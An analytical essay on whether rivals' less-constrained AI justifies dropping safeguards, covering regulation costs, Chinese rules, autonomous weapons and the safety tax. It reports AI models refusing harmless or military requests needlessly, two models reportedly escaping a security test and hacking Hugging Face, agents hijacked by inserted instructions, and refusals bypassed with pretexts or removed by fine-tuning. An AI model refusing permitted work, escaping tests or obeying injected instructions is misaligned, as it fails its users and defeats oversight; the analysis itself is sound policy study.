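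AI that does AI research blurs this distinction, because a developer can't use its newest model to build the next one while it waits for the review. A law could avoid this problem by requiring the review only before public release, not before use inside the company. But a model can also do harm when it is used only inside the company, so lawmakers would have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

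Supporters also argue that rules are hard to undo. A legislature that waits can still act later, but one that acts too early may create an agency and a compliance industry with an interest in keeping the rules. Executive orders are easier to undo than statutes, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order on AI. Even a statute can be easier to adjust than it looks, and by April 2025 the European Commission was already looking for ways to lighten the burden of the EU's AI Act on small firms. The worry about permanence also counts against the ten-year ban, which would have stopped the states from responding to what they learned during that time.

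### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri describes the argument as a wager that a country can "win first, tidy up later". He thinks the wager succeeds only if a burst of unregulated development produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers down, and winning the race makes the country safer. Evidence on how quickly rivals copy advances and how much rules burden developers can test the first two conditions. The third depends on how racing affects security.

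He defines the doctrine as the view that every month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk, which few supporters would accept. Altman wanted sensible regulation, and even Trump doesn't object to guardrails. Refuting that view doesn't refute the milder claim that a particular rule's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

Abiri's main evidence on durability comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7 percent. He rounds these figures to nine and two percent in his summary. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

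Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, so these percentages are easier to interpret when converted into how often voters prefer one model to the other. If the weaker model is rated 1,200, a gap of 9.3 percent means that voters choose the stronger one about 66 percent of the time, and a gap of 1.7 percent means about 53 percent. So the two countries' models had become nearly indistinguishable to voters. But voters judge which answer they like better, and a model that is pleasant to chat with may still be much worse at research or at finding flaws in software.

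The gap between American and Chinese models also narrowed on standard tests. During 2024 it fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and from 24.3 to 1.6 points on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Some of this narrowing was inevitable, because two models that both approach full marks can't have very different scores.

Abiri attributes the convergence partly to falling costs. Training a model as good as GPT-3, an early OpenAI system, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million training its January 2025 model, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though Abiri notes that the model's full development cost was probably much higher. Ideas also spread through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs. These are good reasons to expect followers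 to catch up quickly with any particular advance.

They are weaker reasons to expect the leader to lose its lead. A straight line through Abiri's two Arena figures would have brought the gap to zero by about May 2025. Yet Mills reports that in September 2026 Trump estimated the American lead at roughly a year. His estimate is a guess, not a measurement, and he has an interest in a flattering number. But if it is even half right, the leader has kept advancing while followers copied it.

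Rapid copying also weakens the argument less than Abiri supposes. If a rival matches every advance within six months, a country that stands still for six months loses its lead, so a short-lived advantage can be a reason to hurry. But rapid copying does undermine the promise to add safety rules later, because a country that must renew its lead every few months never reaches a point at which it can safely add them.

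Supporters answer that if some level of AI gives whoever reaches it first a decisive advantage, a lead of a few weeks at the right moment would be enough. The team defending US strategy in the Belfer Center debate relied on this possibility, and Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year of superiority were decisive. Whether supporters are right depends mainly on whether such a threshold exists, and nobody knows. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a paper by the research organization RAND, which concludes that so much about the next phase of AI is unknown that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open. That advice weighs against betting everything on reaching such a threshold first, and also against rules that nobody could later change.

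### What rules cost developers

Abiri's claim that well-designed regulation costs little, and may even speed companies up, has less support. His best evidence comes from Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who studied why Europe's technology companies lag behind America's. She mostly blames fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets, rather than privacy and competition law. She accepts that compliance is a real burden for small firms. If she is right, Cruz should worry less about European-style regulation than about Europe's other policies, but her work does not address mandatory safety testing.

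Several of Abiri's other examples compare the wrong things.

| Example | Abiri's figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's "sandbox" for new financial products | 40 percent less time to reach the market | A supervised trial with the same regulator's usual process |
| US drug approval | Median review down from 26.6 to 9.9 months | A regulator before and after reforms to speed it up |
| IBM's data standards | 58 percent less time to clear outside data | One company before and after it adopted standards for itself |
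| Survey of institutional investors | 57 percent call clear rules the main spur to growth | Opinions about digital assets, not AI |

The first two examples compare a good regulator with a slow one, but Cruz and OpenAI are comparing regulation with no regulation. The drug figures could even support their argument, because a 9.9-month review is quick for a medicine but would use up most of a one-year lead in AI.

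Abiri calls environmental regulation perhaps his strongest evidence. He draws on the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed standards can trigger innovation worth more than the cost of compliance. He cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies and credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with the rise of Tesla.

The analogy is weak for AI. California required carmakers to sell a new product, so the rule rewarded anyone who could build a good electric car. A law that requires safety tests rewards better tests and safer models. Those are worth having, but they don't make the next model more capable. Tesla was also founded in 2003, 13 years after California adopted its mandate, while the AI race is a matter of months. Finally, a foreign carmaker had to obey California's rule to sell cars there, but an American testing law doesn't apply to a Chinese developer that sells only in China.

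Abiri's own article contains some evidence that regulation can be a substantial burden. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. In AI, a mandatory security assessment in China delayed ERNIE Bot, the chatbot of the search company Baidu, by about six months. Abiri uses the case to show that China regulates its developers, but it also shows that regulation can slow them down. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standardized.

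A delay of weeks would barely reduce a one-year lead, but a delay of six months would halve it. Whether regulation would lose the race therefore depends on the particular regulation. The burden on start-ups could be avoided fairly simply by applying the rules only to the few companies that train the most powerful models. Those companies spend billions on computing, so they can afford a compliance department.

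### The same argument in Beijing and London

A version of this argument also exists in China. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI is a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Two years earlier, regulators had softened their draft rules on generative AI before adopting them, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that a model's output be true and accurate. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies "a short-term competitive advantage" over American and European ones. Abiri admits that China's leaders deliberate in private, so their motives must be inferred. The government also kept its political censorship and security assessments, which suggests that it will loosen some controls for speed but keep those it cares about most.

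In Britain, ministers delayed a planned AI bill, partly because they worried that prescriptive rules would scare off investors. This argument is milder than the one about adversaries, since a country can lose investment to a friend as easily as to an enemy. British outlets have also published the adversarial version. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump against Amodei in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, which the website UnHerd published in September 2026.

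When both sides reason this way, neither gains an advantage. If a safety rule delays American and Chinese developers by two months each and both governments drop it, the gap between them stays the same and both countries lose the rule. Abiri's title describes this outcome.

The United States and China have begun to discuss the alternative, joint guardrails on AI, though not very consistently. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump on 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, as saying that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The same day, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails",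 according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail. If the two governments agree on a rule, and each can check that the other keeps it, their race is no longer a reason for either to drop it.

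## Whether rivals' AI is in fact less constrained

Trump's remark that China has no restrictions on AI is wrong about chatbots, since China controls what a public chatbot may write far more tightly than the United States does. The remark may be right about drones, because outsiders know very little about how much China's armed forces let weapons do on their own. Premise 1 can be false for one constraint and true for another in the same country, so a claim that a rival is "less constrained" should specify which constraint it means.

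The evidence also varies in quality. Laws are public, but they may not bind the army. Outsiders can rarely check a leader's promises about what the army will do. Captured weapons are better evidence, though analysts still have to infer a good deal from them.

### China's rules for AI companies

China began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets out the requirements. AI systems must "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". The authorities can demand access to training data and model parameters. Developers must pass a security assessment before launching a public product, and the internet regulator keeps a register of all such products.

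Chinese officials have since added a lot of detail, writing nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Yan, 2026). But in early November China still had no single national AI law, according to Qin Jianhang's Caixin report on plans to write one, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

Those plans came from the national economic planning agency, which on 3 November promised faster legislation and safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, the agency also promised transition periods, guidance to lighten the compliance burden, and "sandboxes" that leave companies more room to experiment. These plans don't constrain anyone until they become rules, and some of them would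 make the rules more lenient.

Remler argues that the Chinese framework is an instrument of political control and not about safety "in the Western sense". This seems right about the rules on content, and it matters if the worry is that a Chinese model will help someone build a weapon. It matters less to the regulatory version of the argument, which is about speed, because a security assessment delays a chatbot's release whatever the censors are looking for.

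In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper, Ferguson (2026) describes a barely controlled race between two superpowers in which "the only constraints are financial and physical". If he means that no treaty limits the race, he had a good case when he wrote in June. But the claim is wrong about Chinese developers, who face other constraints before launching a product.

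The rules do have a large gap. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company or a military laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without being subject to the measures.

### Official warnings about losing control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and emergency response to ensure AI "always remains under human control", as quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise describes Chinese policymakers as preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic researchers.

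On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI globally. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but also that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

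Party officials read *Qiushi*, so the essay is decent evidence that they can now take the loss of control seriously in public, but weak evidence that anyone has constrained AI. Qing asks for red lines, risk warnings and emergency response, but doesn't ask developers to slow down. The essay also promotes a new international AI organisation in Shanghai, which gives Qing a reason to present China as the responsible power. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

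Some Chinese commentators apply premise 1 to the United States. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about who is to blame when AI gets out of control, Zhong (2026) treated the incident as proof that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety. Zhong and the American hawks can't both be right about the same constraint, but they could both be right if Zhong means safety precautions in the laboratory and the hawks mean limits on the military.

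### What binds the Chinese armed forces

China regulates chatbots closely, but its companies have little power to limit what the army does with their models. Since 2017 the country has treated "military-civil fusion", which aims to make commercial advances in AI available to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as a national priority. A law of the same year requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work. Remler concedes that practical obstacles slow the army's adoption of commercial technology, but concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse the party. A Chinese company could hardly have spent a winter disputing two contract terms, as Anthropic did.

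Premise 1 is probably true of China with respect to suppliers' usage policies. This is compatible with strict censorship, because the Communist Party wants control over both what chatbots say and the companies that supply them.

| Constraint | China compared with the United States | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Political limits on public chatbots | Much more constrained | Published rules |
| Security assessment before public release | More constrained | Published rules |
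| Suppliers' limits on military use | Less constrained | Laws, and Remler's reading of them |
| Human approval for attacks | Unknown | Official statements |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Similar on paper | An agreement between Biden and Xi in 2024 |

China's official position on human approval sounds strict. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by a US research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes a Chinese official urging countries to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". How much this rules out depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China defined the autonomous weapons it was concerned about by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns and expands its own functions beyond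 what people expect. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside this definition.

The latest promise is unclear about which decisions it covers. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But in the same sentence, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the limit applied to "major military actions". The second rule is much narrower, since an attack on a single truck is a military decision but not a major action. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Still, the pledge suggests that neither leader wants to be seen defending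 AI that starts wars.

Chinese military writing expresses both enthusiasm for AI and distrust of it. In the PLA's vision of "intelligentized warfare", AI speeds up military decisions, which Remler thinks could shift the balance in a conflict over Taiwan. Yet Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI systems that they could not properly test or trust. Some of the distrust is political. Remler notes that in 2023 Chinese military commentators argued that Western AI systems could subtly influence their users because the systems had learned from data full of Western political values.

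This complicates Robert Work's prediction that authoritarian regimes would delegate killing to machines because they distrust their own officers. A party that insists on absolute control of its army also has reason to distrust an inscrutable machine. Qing, who writes for the party, not the army, also warns that faster command systems and algorithmic misjudgments could quickly escalate a conflict. This evidence doesn't show what the PLA has fielded, and experts who call a technology untrustworthy may just want a bigger budget to fix it.

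### Autonomy in Russian and Ukrainian weapons

Russia makes fewer reassuring statements. In 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia also inherited the Soviet "dead hand", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. The paper adds that such automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground, so even the taboo on letting machines start a nuclear war may be less secure than it looks.

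In the best-documented kind of battlefield autonomy, an operator chooses a target on a video feed and locks on to it, and software then steers the drone through the final approach, even if jamming has cut the link. Because a person chose the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar found that Ukraine had automated particular functions such as navigation but had not reached full autonomy. She reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If those figures are roughly right, much of the benefit of autonomy is available while people still choose the targets.

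In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had attacked targets without human oversight, on a small scale. Saker has a commercial interest in making this claim, but it is still some evidence against the assumption that only dictatorships would try such attacks.

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian strike drone, the V2U, which it believed could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had found a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia processor inside. This is better evidence than a brochure, since the processor could plausibly run software that recognises targets. But it could also run software that waits for an operator to choose the target. To know which the Russians used, investigators would need the software and its settings, or a record of an attack in which no operator could have chosen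 the target. Even then, one such attack wouldn't show whether the practice was routine or an experiment.

Russia has probably tried to field weapons that select their own targets, and Ukraine may have fielded them first. The public evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that Russian forces generally let weapons attack without human approval while their opponents wait for it.

### Criminals, hackers and open-weight models

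Premise 1 is largely true of criminals, and governments can do little to change that. The main reason is that some developers release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave out any filter and can remove trained refusals with a fairly small amount of further training. The developer can't see what they do with the model, so a usage policy is hard to enforce. Laws still apply, but they do little to constrain people who have already decided to break them.

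Such models are common and good. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, and describes a run of new models in early 2026 that anyone could download. Over one recent year, according to research that ifeng cites, Chinese open models made up 17.1 percent of downloads worldwide and American ones 15.8 percent. Because the American share is almost as large, pressure on Beijing alone wouldn't solve the problem. Developers have also built more than 170,000 variants of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of these are presumably harmless, but they show how routinely people modify published models.

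Keeping a model closed keeps its capabilities from rivals only for a while. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher", which requires access only to the teacher's outputs. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites Stanford researchers who used this method in 2023 to produce a capable model for $600. The developer chooses which answers the student learns from and can leave out the teacher's refusals.

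According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such limits could slow the spread of these models, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

The harm from rivals' AI is harder to measure than access to it. Qing writes that criminals used AI in 2026 for automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities around the world, but names neither the cities nor the models. Bessent says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models and concludes that American laboratories must keep their lead, which is different from removing safeguards.

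A security team has a fair complaint if its model refuses to analyse malware while the attacker's model refuses nothing. The team can download an open model too, and The Straits Times notes that Chinese developers promote theirs partly on that basis. A supplier could also offer a less restricted model to defenders whose identity it has checked. Removing the refusals for every customer would give attackers a better model than they have now.

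### Doubts about the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, doubts that China is running the race that Americans describe. His doubt matters because people often infer that a rival must be cutting corners from the belief that it is racing. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They see no sign of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and don't think China's public statements and behavior obviously suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and gain from competitive policies. The US government has also been inconsistent, warning that the race is existential while allowing Nvidia to sell fairly advanced chips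 to China.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* in 2021, objects to the term "arms race". In an arms race, rivals raise military spending unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre argued that spending on military AI did not fit this pattern, and that AI is a general-purpose technology more like electricity than a missile. His point about spending needs newer figures after five years of heavy investment. His other worry, that competitors who believed they were in an arms race might cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems, has held up better. He thought the belief could do this damage even if false. Rendall and colleagues similarly fear that talk of a race could push China into joining one.

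These doubts weaken the inference from racing to recklessness, but they don't refute premise 1, because a country can put few limits on its weapons without racing anyone. A country that is racing hard can also censor every chatbot. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is also about superintelligence, so it has little bearing on whether the PLA's drones need human approval.

The usual reply is that outsiders would find it hard to tell a secret programme from no programme. Rendall and colleagues themselves observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival has fielded a weapon that attacks without human approval. If outsiders would notice such a weapon only 30 percent of the time, seeing nothing should lower the estimate to about 41 percent. If they would notice it 90 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 9 percent.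 A lack of sightings is therefore fairly good evidence about weapons in heavy use in Ukraine, where both sides collect wreckage, but very weak evidence about a Chinese programme that has never been used in combat.

Secrecy is a good reason to stay uncertain, but it can't justify confidence that the rival has removed a constraint. Officials who have classified evidence of the removal can show it to a congressional committee behind closed doors. Those who have none should present the removal as a possibility to prepare for.

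### What would confirm the premise

Confirming that a rival's AI is less constrained would require evidence about a particular constraint on a particular system. For a weapon, the best evidence would be recovered software or logs showing that it chose a target after losing contact with its operator, along with orders or training manuals showing that commanders intended this. Repeated attacks where no signal could reach the drone would support the same conclusion, if investigators could rule out that the operator had locked onto the target earlier. Procurement contracts would be enough to confirm what limits a supplier sets on the use of its AI.

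Language models are easier to check, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and the Energy Department to run classified tests. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments, all weeks or months late. A government that cites Chinese AI as a reason to drop its own safeguards could reasonably assess Chinese systems more often.

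Even proof that a rival has dropped a constraint would not show that the rival gained from it. It might have acted out of desperation, or because its leaders trust machines more than their officers, or without testing the result. According to Remler, AI agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That figure comes from US government tests of hijacking, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the material an agent is working with and the agent obeys them instead of its user. An army that relied on such agents would have less constrained AI than its enemy, but the enemy could hijack that AI more easily.

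## Whether constraints make AI systems less capable

Even if a rival has dropped a constraint, doing the same helps us only if the constraint was reducing our capability, which is premise 2. Researchers have measured this more often than any other part of the argument, although mostly on small models and rarely on military tasks. Their results depend heavily on whether they test what a model can do, what it is willing to do, or how quickly and cheaply it works.

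### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss of performance, speed or money that comes from making a model safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, which raised the possibility that aligned models are weaker than raw ones. Researchers measure the tax on ability by comparing a model's test scores before and after safety training.

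In 2022 OpenAI found such a tax on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback to follow instructions. The model got worse at some tests of reading comprehension and translation, though OpenAI greatly reduced the losses by mixing in some of the original training text. People also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same year, Anthropic reported that training models to be helpful and harmless made small ones worse at standard tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well or better.

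Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, reopened the question. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tried two sets of examples: SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and DirectRefusal, in which it has one short, fixed thought and then refuses.

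| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

This is the best evidence for premise 2, if the premise is about ability. The safest version lost 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. Training on the gentler examples lowered the score by seven points, and the model still gave harmful answers nearly a third of the time. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer a test question asking for the Spanish f-word, but its answer was wrong.

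But the training was crude. DirectRefusal consists of 1,000 examples with very little reasoning, none about mathematics, so it probably also taught the model to reason less about mathematics. The loss in capability also varied by model. Training a different reasoning model on SafeChain lowered its score on a science test by only one point, though it also reduced harmful answers less.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether the refusals or the training method caused the loss. They trained two versions of each of three smaller models on the same DirectRefusal examples, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter, while LoRA freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to add to them. For a 5,000-by-5,000 grid of parameters, ordinary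 fine-tuning can adjust 25 million numbers, while the smallest LoRA correction uses only 10,000.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that ordinary fine-tuning made models safer but worse at reasoning, as Huang and colleagues had found earlier. LoRA, a more limited form of fine-tuning, made the models about as safe and left their reasoning close to the original, with some scores falling slightly and others rising. Both versions learned from the same refusals, so most of the loss in reasoning must have come from changing the model more than the refusals required. However, Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test the models against users who try to trick them, and LoRA worked less well on models that follow instructions but lack special training in reasoning.

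### Training that improves safety and usefulness together

Later methods try to change only what needs to change. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that a cautious model and an incautious one differ most in the first ten or so tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. In their method, the model writes its own answer, and a frozen copy of it with extra safety instructions acts as its teacher. Training moves the model towards the teacher where the two would choose different next words, and barely changes it where their choices would be similar.

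Researchers tried a newer safety method on five open models. In the best case, harmful answers from a model with eight billion parameters fell from 27 to 2 percent, while its average reasoning score rose from 84.0 to 86.6. That improvement is somewhat doubtful because it came entirely from two coding tests, and the model did slightly worse at mathematics and science. An older safety method also raised one of the coding scores by about ten points, so almost any further training may have helped. Three of the five models lost some reasoning ability, with the smallest falling the most, from 51.7 to 48.0.

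Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, attack the conflict between safety and reasoning directly. At each step of training, their method works out one change to the parameters that would improve safety, *s*, and another that would improve reasoning, *r*. If the product *s·r* is zero or positive, the safety change does no harm to reasoning and the method leaves it alone. If the product is negative, the method replaces *s* with

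*s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r*

which removes the part of the safety change that points against reasoning. Take a model with only two parameters, where *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−1, 2). The product is −1, so the corrected change is (0, 2), which keeps everything in *s* except the part that would undo *r*. The guarantee is only approximate, because it holds for very small steps and real training steps are larger.

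The approximation seems to be good enough. On three open models, average safety scores rose from 31, 44 and 66 percent to 83, 93 and 94 percent, while average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

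A developer can also work on safety before this fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, which had only a marginal effect on its general capabilities.

Expert opinion has shifted along with these results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defined the safety tax as something that will "inevitably" reduce general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The newer view fits the evidence better. Careless training can still greatly reduce a model's abilities, but this is a reason to train more carefully and gives little support to the claim that safe models must be weak.

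Most of these experiments used open models that are small by current standards, and the companies with the strongest models rarely publish comparisons of those models with and without safety training. Safety training could therefore reduce a frontier model's capabilities more than these results suggest, although the trend since 2022 suggests that larger models lose less.

Newer methods still cause needless refusals. Before safety training, the seven-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. Afterward, it refused 47.7 percent. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the figure to 22.3 percent but made the model slightly less safe. The model's reasoning was intact, but it was still nearly five times as likely to refuse these requests as it had been originally. For a military user, such refusals may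 matter far more than the loss of a point or two on an exam.

### Military questions that models refuse

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on models refusing military questions. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that soldiers would realistically and commonly ask, and that current models were likely to refuse. The researchers then tested 31 public models on them.

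They counted outright refusals and deflections, where a model avoids the question, for example by staying very general. They separately counted replies where a model lacked the information, which don't indicate whether it was willing to answer, and blank replies, which probably came from filters.

| Model | Developer | Answered | Refused | Deflected or blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
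| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 54.3% | 42.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |

DeepSeek R1 had the highest answer rate of the 31 models, and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest. A soldier who asked such questions would have found many of these models close to useless. Answer rates did not really follow nationality. Supporters of the less-constraint argument can point out that DeepSeek R1 is Chinese, but so are MiniMax M2 and Kimi K2, which answered 22.3 percent, and most of the models from Google, Meta and xAI answered more than either. Models from Anthropic, which the department excluded, answered far more of the questions than models from OpenAI,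 which made a deal with the department hours later.

Models' willingness to answer also had little relation to their ability. GPT-5.2 is much more capable than Gemma 3 4B, a Google model small enough to run on a laptop, but Gemma answered 38.3 percent of the questions. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 percent with its reasoning mode off and 16.6 percent with it on, although reasoning usually helps models with hard questions.

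These figures have serious limits. All the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, and they conclude that armed forces need models built for military use. The company hasn't released the veterans' questions, so outsiders can't judge how many a sensible supplier would want its public model to answer. The scoring also records only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right.

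Above all, the veterans chose questions likely to provoke refusals, so the questions don't represent ordinary military use. If a model refuses 95 percent of such questions and they make up 1 percent of a headquarters' requests, the headquarters loses about 1 percent of its requests to refusals. If they make up 20 percent, it loses 19 percent. Nobody has published the true share, and it surely differs between a logistics office and a special forces team. Even within the study, the choice of questions made a large difference. When three AI models wrote 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, GPT-5.2's answer rate rose from 4.2 to 15.9 percent and DeepSeek R1's from 66.7 to 86.7 percent.

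FitzGerald and colleagues also made one of their company's military models refuse less often. Its answer rate on the veterans' questions rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2 percent.

So refusals can make a model less useful without reducing its underlying ability. The model could already produce most of those answers but declined to, which supports premise 2 if the premise is about willingness. But if refusals had been holding back the model's other skills, its scores on other tasks should have risen, and they fell slightly. Being able to change refusals separately also helps the critics on premise 5, because a supplier can then change them for one customer without rebuilding the model or altering everyone else's version. FitzGerald and colleagues want to drop only the behaviours that stop soldiers from doing their jobs, and to keep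 many of the others. However, the model still left about 30 percent of the questions unanswered, so it doesn't follow that the remaining refusals could be removed with as little effect on other tasks.

More recent testing suggests that some military refusals are easy to bypass. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half of the commercial models tested by Vals AI, an evaluation company, identified targets as soon as a user asked. Almost all did so once the user offered an innocent pretext. A refusal that a soldier can overcome with one sentence is a small burden in wartime, but it is also a weak safeguard because an enemy can overcome it the same way.

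### The Centers for Disease Control and Fable 5's biology filters

The government's favourite example of a harmful refusal in the Anthropic litigation came from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts there until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The fix evidently took some time, because Anthropic described the problem as "almost resolved" in an email to the department during the contract talks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the agency considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it disliked the solution.

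The court's order contains no count of the refused prompts and no estimate of how much work the refusals delayed, so the episode can't show how often such refusals happen.

In June 2026, Anthropic created the same problem on purpose and on a larger scale by releasing two versions of one model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations. Fable 5 is for the public and has filters that block risky requests or pass them to a weaker model. Because the underlying model is the same, any difference between them comes from the constraints.

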